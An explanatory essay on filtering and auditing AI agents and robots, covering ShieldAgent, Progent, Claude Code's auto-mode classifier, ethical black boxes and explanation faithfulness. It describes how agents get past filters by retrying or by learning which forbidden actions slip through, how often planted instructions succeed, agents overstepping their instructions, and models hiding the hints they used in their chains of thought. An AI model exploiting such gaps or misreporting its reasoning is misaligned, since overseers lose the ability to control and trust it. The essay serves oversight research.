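ShieldAgent uses a language model to turn policy documents into logical rules and groups them by the actions they concern. When the guarded agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and breaks each into simple statements, such as "the user has given consent". It finds out which statements are true by searching the agent's history and calling other models, and code then checks whether the rules hold. It then uses weights learned from examples to estimate how well the situation fits the rules with and without the action. It permits the action unless doing so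 worsens the fit by more than a set tolerance.

The code in the middle can work out exactly which rules are broken, given the statements. But models classify those statements as true or false, and the weights can let an action through even when it breaks a minor rule. Chen and colleagues introduced the weights because treating every extracted rule as absolute would cause too many false alarms, which is sensible when some of the rules may be wrong. Still, the resulting filter is quite far from one that stops every violation.

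ShieldAgent judged 91% of the recorded runs in its test correctly, with 4.8% false alarms, and took 31 to 34 seconds per run. GPT-4o, a general language model, took about six seconds when asked directly for a verdict and was right about three-quarters of the time. Chen and colleagues also had ShieldAgent guard an agent while it worked. On GitLab, a site for sharing code, the share of successful tasks that complied with the policies rose from 23% to 51%, a large improvement, though almost half still broke a policy.

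| System | What it can express | Errors in its own tests | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec: code applies written rules | Any condition that someone can program | Stopped all dangerous household tasks and over 90% of risky programs; completed safe tasks fell from 59% to 54% | 1–3 milliseconds for a check |
| Progent: code applies a policy that a model writes | Which tools the agent may use, and with which arguments | 1.0% and 3.9% of planted instructions succeeded | A check by code, plus a model's answer whenever the policy needs writing or updating |
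| ShieldAgent: a model applies rules taken from documents | Policies in ordinary language | 91% of verdicts right, 4.8% false alarms | 31–34 seconds for a run |

The error figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems, and they may not hold for new tasks. Shi and colleagues tested three trained detectors of planted instructions on AgentDojo, and all three missed many planted instructions and raised many false alarms, although such detectors can do well on material that resembles their training data.

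### A learner that adapts to the filter

The filter's 5% miss rate, treated as fixed in the arithmetic above, also depends on which forbidden actions the machine proposes. A machine that learns with the filter in place can change which ones it proposes, as Ofria's self-copying programs did when they evolved to pass his test.

The linear reward-inaction scheme shows how fast it can happen. Suppose a learner has 20 ways of doing something forbidden and starts by choosing each equally often. The filter recognises 19 of them and always misses the last, so it misses 5% of attempts. A blocked attempt earns no reward and leaves the probabilities unchanged, while the one that gets through is rewarded every time. With $a = 0.1$, the probability of choosing it after ten rewards is

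$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.67.$$

The filter now misses two attempts out of three, though nobody has changed it and the learner has no idea that it exists.

Baum and colleagues suggest finding and closing the gaps in a fixed filter. This works better for coded rules than for trained filters, because an engineer can read the condition that let an action through. The gaps in a trained filter are scattered among inputs that nobody has listed, and closing one by further training can open another. Developers could instead keep the filter's verdicts out of the agent's training, or reserve a separate filter for testing only.

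An agent can also get past a filter without further training by trying again. When Progent blocks a call, it gives the reason and asks the agent to try other tools or arguments. According to the guide at claudefa.st, Claude Code likewise tries another approach after a block. This is useful after a false alarm, but if each new version of a forbidden action had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an agent that tried 14 versions would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that after repeated blocks, the system eventually asks the user. The user then has to decide, but about far fewer cases, and ones where there is reason for suspicion.

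### Layers and shared errors

Sharma and colleagues don't expect any one filter to be reliable. They compare their defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice is covered by the next. How much this helps depends on how the filters are combined. The table covers the same million actions as before, now checked by two filters. Each is assumed to have the earlier error rates and to make errors independently of the other.

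| The system blocks an action if | Forbidden actions that pass | Permitted actions it blocks | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| the only filter objects | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| either of two filters objects | 0.25 | about 19,900 | 0.5% |
| both filters object | 9.75 | about 100 | 47% |

Requiring both to object spares the reviewers most of their work but lets nearly twice as many violations through. Auto mode makes roughly this trade. According to gu-log (2026), a website that summarises Anthropic's figures, adding a second stage to the quick first one reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of real tool calls but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, so the true rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%.

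The assumption that the filters err independently is doubtful when developers have trained them on similar data. If each filter misses a share $m$ of the forbidden actions, and $r$ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m).$$

With $m = 5\%$, this is 0.25% if the misses are unrelated ($r = 0$) and 5% if they always coincide ($r = 1$). At $r = 0.5$ it is 2.6%, about ten times the rate for unrelated misses. In that case, blocking whenever either filter flags an action still roughly doubles the false alarms but only halves the misses.

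Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They scored about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks with a probe and with two separate models of different sizes. The two models' scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger model's, and the probe and the larger model together stopped more attacks than the two models together. All three had learned from the same kind of data, so the probe's advantage probably came from its input, which is Claude's internal numbers rather than the text. But these were known attacks, and a low correlation between scores does not guarantee that the filters will miss different attacks in future.

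A filter can also share errors with the agent it guards. According to Claude Almanac, a reference site, auto mode's filter is Claude Sonnet 4.6, whichever Claude model is doing the work. Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports that the filter does not receive the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. This removes one way a mistake could spread, but the two models may still make the same mistake separately. For example, if a user asks the agent to clean up a project's old branches and the agent wrongly includes a colleague's branch, a similar model might well misread the request in the same way.

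BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with tasks of this kind, including cleaning up branches and restarting services. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. Some of the bad actions never reached the trained filter, but it missed 70% of those that did. Ambiguous instructions, rather than shared training, could explain these misses, since the test varied how specific the instructions were and Anthropic warns that the filter may allow risky actions when the user's intention is ambiguous. A Claude model also did most of the grading, with people checking its verdicts, so the grades could contain some of the same misreadings.

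Progent suggests that giving a filter different information can matter more than using a different model. In the main tests, GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies. But it wrote the opening policy from the user's request alone, before anyone else's text could influence it. That policy by itself reduced the success rate of planted instructions on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. This separation helps less when the model misreads the request, because the agent and the policy would both start from the same error.

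### A fixed core of coded rules

Some rules don't need a trained filter. Code can block every payment above 100 euros, or every message to an address outside an approved list, however the agent phrases its request. If the code's decision is final, an error by the trained filter can't let these actions through. As with Lumbreras's filter, this works only for actions that the code can recognise and that have to pass through it.

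Progent allows for such a core, since an organisation can write general policies that stay fixed for all tasks, and no policy that a model writes later can permit a call they forbid. On ASB, many of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Hand-written rules reduced the success of planted instructions there to zero. The people who wrote the rules knew which tools to trust, which the model had no way to find out.

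The core has to consist mainly of prohibitions. According to claudefa.st, Claude Code applies the user's own "allow" and "deny" rules before its trained filter, so commands on either list never reach the filter. A user who allowed all Python programs, to avoid being asked about each one, would let the agent do almost anything without a check. Auto mode therefore suspends such broad permissions while it runs.

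## What must be visible, and to whom

A user can read a list of commands that an agent may not run, but nobody can tell what a trained filter has learned to block by reading its weights. Even the readable list doesn't explain why the agent tried to run a forbidden command, or why it preferred one permitted command to another. Transparency means being able to find out such things, and what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. Charisi and colleagues therefore think that people have to decide what must be transparent, and to whom, before they ask how to achieve it.

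Transparency in this sense means that something about a system is visible to a particular person in a form that serves that person's purpose. A printout of a network's weights might help an engineer who wants to copy the network, but it is useless to a patient who wants to dispute a decision.

### Five things that can be visible

Suppose an elderly man asks his care robot for a glass of whisky, and the robot doesn't bring it. From the records of many households, the robot has learned to withhold alcohol from people who have just taken a sleeping pill. A sensor in the man's pill box registered the box opening at eight o'clock. The table lists five things about this refusal that somebody might be able to see.

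| What is visible | In the case of the whisky | What can still be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Anyone can download the robot's programs | What the robot has learned, if that consists of a network's weights |
| A readable model | The maker's engineers can read the rule "no alcohol within six hours of a sleeping pill" | Whether the robot applied the rule that evening |
| An explanation of one decision | The robot tells the man that he took a sleeping pill at eight | The other grounds on which it would refuse a drink |
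| A record of events | A log shows that the pill box opened at 8:00 and that the robot refused a request at 8:40 | What the first event had to do with the second |
| Answers about other cases | The man asks what would happen without the pill, and the robot answers that it would bring the whisky | What the robot did last night |

Each of these can exist without the other four. A maker can publish the code of a robot whose weights nobody understands, or keep a readable rule as a trade secret. A robot can explain each refusal as it happens but store nothing, or keep a log for years without being able to answer questions.

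Knowing a system's general rules may also leave one person's case unexplained. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, imagine a program for courts that treats every defendant named Aloysius as extremely likely to reoffend. The name is so rare that a good summary of the program would leave this rule out. A defendant named Aloysius would learn nothing from the summary about what mattered most in his case.

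*Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2023) ranks some kinds of transparency by how hard they are to build into a machine. The scale starts with a black box, followed by a black box with a second model that explains its decisions afterwards, then a machine whose learning process people understand formally, and finally one whose major decisions people can follow step by step. The paper proposes a minimum level for each type of machine that makes moral decisions.

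A higher place on this scale does not always help the person asking. The linear reward-inaction automaton, for example, has a formally understood learning process. If the care robot learned this way, the theorems about that process would not help the man with the empty glass, but a short explanation from a second model might, if it were true.

### Who needs to see what

Charisi and colleagues cite a Robohub poll on a similar case, whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink. Respondents' answers depended on who owned the robot. If the alcoholic's daughter bought it, she, her father and the maker may each want something different from the robot, and each will have different questions when it refuses to bring the drink.

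The man himself should not have to discover the robot's rules by trial and error, but he probably won't sit through a long course about them. Charisi and colleagues suggest that owners of care robots might choose among a few preset options, such as more or less privacy, though they expect many people to keep the default setting. To help people choose, the robot could describe what would happen in different situations under each option. In a driverless car, the law might fix the settings, but a driver who may have to take over still needs to know how the car will behave, and a passenger needs a way to find out why it has stopped.

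One proposal for someone living with a robot is a button labelled "Why did you do that?" When the person presses it, the robot explains its last action in synthesised speech. This is fairly easy to build if the robot has a fixed set of responses, since the designers can write an explanation for each. It is much harder if the robot has learned its norms, because nobody wrote down the reasons for its responses.

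A robot that simulates its options, using something like Winfield's consequence engine, could go further by letting the man ask "What would you do?" about some situation and watch its internal simulation run on a laptop. After an accident, an investigator could replay the simulation from the moments before it, including the options the robot rejected.

A certifier has to reach a verdict before the robot enters anyone's home. Charisi and colleagues imagine makers writing down the robot's norms for the certifier in a standard format, an "Ethics Markup Language". The file would be stored in the robot, where the certifier could read it but hackers could not change it. In 2017 there were no standards to compare it with. The proposal also suits robots with written rules much better than robots that learn. To put the care robot's rule about sleeping pills in the file, someone would have to extract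 it from the robot's network. The certifier would then need evidence that the robot follows the rule.

If the case goes to court, lawyers and expert witnesses need to understand the robot's norms, how it reasons from them, and the data from the incident. Charisi and colleagues expect resistance here because manufacturers may regard the reasoning process as their intellectual property. A psychologist might also have to judge whether the robot caused its user mental harm.

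Finally, the public needs enough information to decide which machines it wants to live with and to lobby its representatives. Charisi and colleagues add that a society that wants to have confidence in, say, driverless cars should accept some collective responsibility for the norms the cars follow. Publishing the norms seems insufficient for that, because people can hardly share responsibility for a rule they could read but had no say in adopting.

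### A flight recorder for robots

Accident investigators need data collected before the accident. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data about the robot's internal state. Robohub's *back to robot coding part 2 the ethical black box* (2021) argues that without such a recorder it will be more or less impossible to investigate robot accidents, or even near misses.

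According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *the open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, the box is called "ethical" because the project considers it irresponsible to deploy social robots without one. The box itself is no more ethical than any other recorder.

Suppose the robot brings the whisky although the man has taken his pill, and he falls on the stairs. If the pill-box sensor failed, the investigator would turn to its supplier. If the sensor worked but the robot had no rule about sleeping pills, the investigator would turn to the people who trained the robot. If the robot had the rule but ranked it below obeying the man, the investigator would turn to whoever chose the ranking. To tell these cases apart, the log has to include more than movements and sensor readings. Charisi and colleagues want it to include the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning in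 the moments before an accident.

If a neural network made the decision, those states are long lists of numbers. The box can store them accurately and the investigator may still not learn why the network made that decision. An engineer could load them into a copy of the network and test changes, so the record is still better than none.

Charisi and colleagues left open what the box should record, how often, for how long, and how to protect people's privacy. Privacy is a serious problem in a home, because anyone who can use the log to explain a fall can also learn from it how much the man drinks. Charisi and colleagues favoured one mandatory standard for all driverless cars and different standards for other uses. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, later drafted an open standard for recording a robot's sensor data, movements and control decisions.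 Robohub's *a draft open standard for an ethical black box* (2022) reports that the project had by then built and tested boxes for the e-puck and another robot, MIRO.

### Levels of transparency

IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, turned the needs of different groups into requirements that a tester can check. It published the final standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Each group has five levels of transparency, which IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes as ranging "from minimally acceptable to stringent".

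Level 3 for users is close to the "Why did you do that?" button. The user must be able to get a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done by asking for it. The care robot meets this requirement if the man can press a button after the refusal and hear that he took a sleeping pill at eight. A printed manual listing the rule about pills would not be enough, nor would an email from the maker a week later. A tester can check whether the robot gives explanations by staging several refusals and pressing the button after each, but this does not show whether the explanations are true.

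Each group has its own levels, so a robot can score high for investigators and low for users, for instance by keeping an excellent log that only the maker can open. Designers can use the levels as a specification, and inspectors can use them to assess a finished system. The standard does not specify which level a robot needs, so somebody still has to judge whether, for example, level 3 is enough for a man who lives alone and is hard of hearing.

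### A robot built for inspection

Filtering, inspection and proof are easier to combine if engineers plan for all three from the start. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues did this in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). They rebuilt the consequence engine for humanoid Nao robots as a separate "ethical layer" between the part of the controller that proposes tasks and the part that moves the robot.

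1. The ordinary controller proposes tasks, such as walking to object A or to object B.
2. A simulation module predicts the result of each task. It measures how close the person and the robot would come to danger and how far the robot would end up from its objective.
3. If every proposed task would let the person come too close to danger, a planner adds three more. In each, the robot walks to a different point on the person's expected path to intercept them.
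4. A decision module compares the tasks and passes the best one on.
5. An ethical black box stores the results from the other modules with the time of each entry.

With the planner, the layer can add a rescue that the ordinary controller did not propose.

The decision module ranks tasks using rules based on Asimov's laws. Of two tasks, it chooses the one that keeps the person further from danger. If they tie, it chooses the one that better carries out a human order, and if they still tie, the one that is safer for the robot. Two tasks tie on a measure when both meet a fixed threshold.

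An earlier version combined the measurements into a single score, which Bremner and colleagues dropped because such scores were hard to understand and verify. A log of scores might show only that one task received 7.3 and another 6.9. The new log contains the facts the program assumed, the rule it applied and how each pair of tasks compared. An investigator can see from it that the robot chose one interception point over another because both kept the person safe and the first was less dangerous for the robot. The thresholds are also visible, so an inspector who found an unusually large safety distance for the robot itself would know that it tended to protect itself.

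In the trials, one Nao robot had the ethical layer and a second stood in for a person. They walked in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena where object A counted as dangerous and object B as safe.

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal was A, and the "person" stood still | It went to B |
| The "person" had ordered it to go to A | It went to A |
| The "person" walked towards A, and the robot's own goal was B | It intercepted the "person", then went to B |
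| The "person" walked towards A after ordering the robot to go there | It intercepted the "person", then went to A |

In a fifth trial, an extra rule told the robot to allow itself more time at the interception point if the person was still far from danger. It then met the "person" on the path instead of approaching from the side, but closer to the dangerous object. (The researchers had also reduced the safety distances to give the new rule room to work.)

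Bremner and colleagues report one run of each trial and call it representative, so the trials demonstrate the design but do not measure how often it fails. Four cameras tracked both robots, and people had told the program which object was dangerous. Like Arkin's governor, the robot did not have to work out the situation for itself.

The proof covers only the decision module. A program translated the module's code into a form that a model checker could search, an improvement on the 2015 proof, for which people had rewritten the engine by hand. The checker tried every combination of results that the comparisons could return. When there were two tasks to choose from, the check took less than a minute for each of three properties based on Asimov's laws, and all three held.

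Bremner and colleagues gave up on checking three tasks after a week. They also tried to prove that the module always chooses something, but the checker quickly found a counterexample. If the first task ranks above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first, no task is best, so the module selects none. Real distances cannot be circular in this way, so they added the assumption that the comparisons are consistent. All four properties then held for three tasks, though each of the three properties based on Asimov's laws took about three days to check.

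Bremner and colleagues considered three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but the robot in the rescue trials chose among five. One can easily argue by hand that the result extends to five, since the module compares tasks in pairs, but they did not verify this with the model checker. They accept that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, and claim to show only that it acts for the right reasons, given the information it has.

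### Decision logs for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model has no short list of readable rules to log. *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing the agent's users a "filtered decision log" instead. The log is "filtered" because it presents a selection from the technical record of a run. It does not block actions, and is unrelated to Lumbreras's filtered decision-making despite the similar name.

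In one example, an agent advises a fictional mathematics student on careers. It consults five sources, including his marks, his projects and his social media profile, and recommends that he become a policy analyst. The log shows a short rationale beside the answer and lists the sources in order of "influence", with the social media profile at the top. The student can exclude that source and rerun the agent, which then recommends data science.

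The influence scores come from a separate program, so they don't depend on the language model's own account of what it did. This program turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. For each source it calculates

$$S = 0.4\,A + 0.3\,R + 0.2\,P + 0.1\,D,$$

where $A$ is the source's similarity to the final answer and $R$ its average similarity to the related steps of the agent's reasoning. $P$ is the share of those steps that are more than slightly similar to it. $D$ equals $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of those steps. If there are none, the weights become 0.8 for $A$ and 0.2 for $D$. The social media profile had $A = 0.68$ and $D = 1$, so its score was $0.8 \times 0.68 + 0.2 = 0.74$. The log marks scores from 0.70 upwards as "high". The profile therefore owes its mark to the 0.2 that every source without reasoning steps receives.

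Anbalagan and colleagues state that the scores measure resemblance, not causation. A source can strongly influence an answer without resembling it. For example, a list of the man's medicines might lead an assistant to drop whisky from its suggestions and recommend camomile tea, and that answer might have little in common with the list.

They therefore tested the ranking by removing sources. In all three of their examples, removing the top source changed the answer more than removing the bottom one. The new answer's similarity to the old was 0.72 to 0.78 without the top source and 0.89 to 0.93 without the bottom one. This is evidence that the ranking reflects something about how the answer depends on its sources, but it comes from only three pairs of removals with invented data. Language models can also word an answer differently each time, and the test did not include reruns with nothing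 removed for comparison. The ranking scores are a poor guide to the size of an effect. In the investment example they ranged only from 0.66 to 0.70, although removing the top source changed the answer much more than removing the bottom one.

Fifty people with a background in computing also tried the system, and 46 gave a thumbs-up when asked whether the ranking had helped them understand and trust the recommendation. Nobody used a version without the log for comparison. Because one question covered both understanding and trust, the answers cannot show whether people understood more or only trusted more. Anbalagan and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations led users to overestimate their understanding. They describe their own study as formative and plan a controlled one.

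### Logs and instructions in European law

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit decisions. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The provider (usually the maker) and the deployer (the organisation using the system) must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

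The provider must also design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, and known limitations and risks, as well as the arrangements for human oversight and how to collect and read the logs. These duties mainly concern what deployers and authorities can see. A log of events could meet the recording requirement without containing the reason for any decision.

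The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and on August 2, 2028 for those in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Whether a record restores accountability

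Matthias thought that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody could have predicted it. A black-box recorder does not make the care robot any more predictable on the evening of the fall. Charisi and colleagues warn that transparency is not the same as accountability, although it is hard to hold anyone accountable without it.

A record does help when somebody had control but nobody can tell who. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, gives the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Those who might have been responsible included the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state that had allowed the test. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Coeckelbergh adds a problem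 of "many things", since a faulty sensor may cause an accident by affecting software that works as designed. Some of those involved may also have reason to misrepresent their part. Without a record that investigators can trace, whoever gives the least convincing account may be held responsible.

Records also help people foresee later accidents. Once an investigation has shown that the robot brings whisky when the pill-box sensor fails, the maker can no longer plead ignorance if it leaves the sensor as it is. Any gap in responsibility would then be much smaller for the second accident of a given kind than for the first. This depends on somebody reading the records and sharing what they learn, but Bremner and colleagues note that carmakers have let only their own experts use the data from vehicle recorders.

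Coeckelbergh goes further by changing what responsibility requires. Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that people are responsible for an action only if they control it and know what they are doing. A judge who relies on a risk score without knowing how the program calculated it fails the knowledge condition. But responsibility is also owed *to* someone. The defendant can reasonably ask the judge "Why?", and a judge who cannot answer has failed the defendant as well. Coeckelbergh calls this obligation answerability. On this view, the machine must be transparent enough for a human being to explain the decision to the person it affects, though the machine need not produce the explanation. The human being must select what that person wants and needs to know.

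This avoids part of Matthias's argument, because people can owe an answer for something they could not predict. The man's daughter can ask the care company why it put a learning robot in her father's home, what it knew about the sensor, and who decided that the robot should obey him. Those questions are about choices that people made and had control over. "The sensor failed" explains the fall, but a reason in Coeckelbergh's sense would have to come from someone who can defend the decision to rely on that sensor. Matthias could rightly reply that owing an answer is not the same as being to blame, though whether anyone is to blame depends partly on how good the answer is.

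A decision-maker can be open about how they decide and still decide badly. Grant and colleagues describe a judge who decides bail by flipping a coin and openly admits it. The judge still wrongs the defendant, who was entitled to have the relevant facts considered. Grant and colleagues conclude that decision-makers also have duties about how they decide that disclosure cannot satisfy. A care company that published every log but never corrected the sensor would be in a similar position.

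The remaining objection is that a record explains a fall only after it has happened. Coeckelbergh worries most about automated trading and missile defence, where machines decide so quickly, and sometimes so often, that "the 'Why?' always comes too late". He suggests society should consider whether to allow so much automation there at all. Certification and "What would you do?" questions can come before the harm, but they cover only the situations somebody thinks to ask about. The care robot's decision, unlike the missile system's, can usually wait. If the robot refuses the whisky by mistake, the man can ask why, explain that he only opened the pill box to count the pills, and have his drink a few minutes late.

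## Whether the reasons shown are the reasons that operated

The man's conversation with the robot helps him only if the sleeping pill was the reason for the refusal. Suppose the robot has learned to refuse alcohol to anyone who asks after half past eight, and a separate program explains each refusal by picking the most plausible event from the log. The pill box opened at eight, so the robot gives the pill as its reason. The man explains that he was only counting his pills, but the robot still refuses because it is after half past eight.

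An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the factors that produced the decision. The robot's explanation is plausible, and the refusal might have been wise, but the explanation is unfaithful.

This matters for compliance because some rules concern the reasons for a decision. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) gives the example of a ban on using gender or sexual orientation in recruitment. Under such a ban, a firm may reject a woman, but not because she is a woman. A filter that receives only the rejection cannot determine whether her gender was the reason.

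### Changing one factor at a time

The basic test is to change the factor that the explanation names and leave everything else alone. Write $f(x)$ for the decision on the facts $x$, and $x'$ for the same facts with the named factor changed. If that factor made the difference, then

$$f(x') \neq f(x).$$

A tester could delete the pill-box event from the robot's records, set the clock to 8:40 and ask for whisky again. If the robot still refuses, the pill did not make the difference. The tester can also look for omissions by leaving the pill in the records and setting the clock back an hour. If the robot now brings the drink, the explanation left out something that mattered.

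Both tests can mislead. Suppose the robot has learned two rules, one about pills and one about the hour, and either is enough to make it refuse. If the tester removes only the pill or changes only the clock, the robot still refuses, although both rules applied originally. The tester has to change both at once to discover this. With twenty possible factors, there are 190 pairs to try and more than a million combinations in all.

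The altered facts should also describe a situation that could occur. How a program responds to a 20-year-old applicant with thirty years of experience reveals little about how it treats ordinary applicants. The system also works out some factors itself on the way to its decision, and changing one of those means intervening inside the system rather than altering the facts it is given.

### Must a short explanation be false?

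Charisi and colleagues doubt that people can ever get a faithful explanation from a sufficiently complex system. They compare explaining such a system to telling small children that babies come from the store, and conclude that anything a person could follow will be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie". Their argument has four steps:

1. A complex system may base a decision on a million features, each with its own weight.
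2. People can follow only a short explanation.
3. A short explanation lists a few of the most important features and ignores the rest.
4. Therefore the explanation is at least partly false.

The first three steps are often true, but the fourth does not follow from them. An explanation can leave things out without being false, and how much an omission matters depends on how the influence is spread. Suppose the robot adds up a million contributions, one from each feature, and refuses the drink if the total exceeds 5. If the pill contributes 8 and everything else together contributes between −1 and 1, the total is at least 7. "You took a sleeping pill" leaves out the other 999,999 features but is still true, since they could not have reversed the decision. But if each of the million features contributes 0.00001, the total is 10 and the ten largest together supply a hundred-thousandth of it,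 so any short list would be misleading.

The argument shows that a short explanation of a complex system cannot be complete. The story about the store is a poor comparison because it is false, rather than true but incomplete.

An incomplete explanation can hide what a regulator is looking for. If a customer's race influences an insurance price through two hundred small clues, the insurer's list of the five most important factors may include none of them. The list would be accurate but of no use to anyone checking for discrimination.

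### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a stricter version of the argument. She is mainly concerned with explanations from a second, simpler model built to imitate the original. If the second model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a person reading an explanation doesn't know whether it is one of the wrong ones.

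An imitation can closely match a program's verdicts while relying on different factors. Rudin's example is a program that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such programs use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, an imitation could predict the program's verdicts fairly well with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black". The test of changing one factor would expose the mismatch, because altering only the recorded race would change the imitation's verdict but not the original's.

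Rudin thinks this happened in the dispute about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate the scores. The model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders could not settle this by reading the COMPAS formula, because it is a trade secret.

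Her answer is to stop explaining such models and use ones that people can read. A program called CORELS produced this one from data on defendants in Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
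4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules are the whole model, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. On the Florida data, their error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A defendant can also check the entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three.

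The rules can be readable and still be unfair. They predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. People can at least see this difference and object to it, which they could not do with a secret score.

CORELS finds its rules by minimising

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is hard in general, but CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data.

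Rudin's case is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of offences, where she reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1%, and the team gained much more from understanding the results and correcting the data. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model does as well. A weaker rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how well a readable model performs.

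Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though she thinks designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. A readable rule such as "brake if a pedestrian is within ten metres" still needs a component to detect the pedestrian, usually a neural network. Nobody has a readable substitute for a language-model agent, because no short list of rules can write a program or answer an email. Rudin's stronger proposal would therefore not affect such agents, and people who want to know an agent's reasons would still have to get them from a system they cannot read.

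### Explanations made afterwards

One popular method for image classifiers is the *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that mattered for the label. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much the score for a label would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For pixel $x_i$ and the score $S_c$ for label $c$, the brightness of the map is

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

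Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky, for which the map that supposedly explains the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". Both maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. She adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see the problem.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a harsher test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so any map that depended on that learning should have changed. The maps from the plain calculation above did change, but those from guided backpropagation, which works backwards from the label and discards negative influences along the way, hardly changed.

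Guided backpropagation had produced attractive maps with crisp outlines. The test suggests that these outlines came largely from the edges in the photograph, which stay the same whatever the network has learned. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still not show how the network used the husky's ears.

### The chain of thought

A chain of thought looks more promising, because the model writes it before it answers and can use it to work the answer out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether it is faithful. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to one of the answers. The hint might say that a professor favoured that answer, or it might be a note that appeared to come from unauthorised access to a computer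 system. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

To test for omissions, the researchers added a hint to each question, so when the model's answer changed, they knew the hint was the reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For hints that involved unauthorised access, Claude did so 41% of the time and R1 19%. Training on difficult mathematics and programming tasks made Claude's chains of thought more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

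These figures cover only cases where a hint changed the answer, so they don't mean that three-quarters of what Claude wrote was false. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but when it can solve a problem only by writing down intermediate steps, more of the reasoning that produces the answer has to appear in the text. Both models also date from early 2025.

A model's account of how it added two numbers can have little to do with how it reached the result, according to earlier work cited by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, who are neuroscientists, point out that people also invent explanations of their own mental processes.

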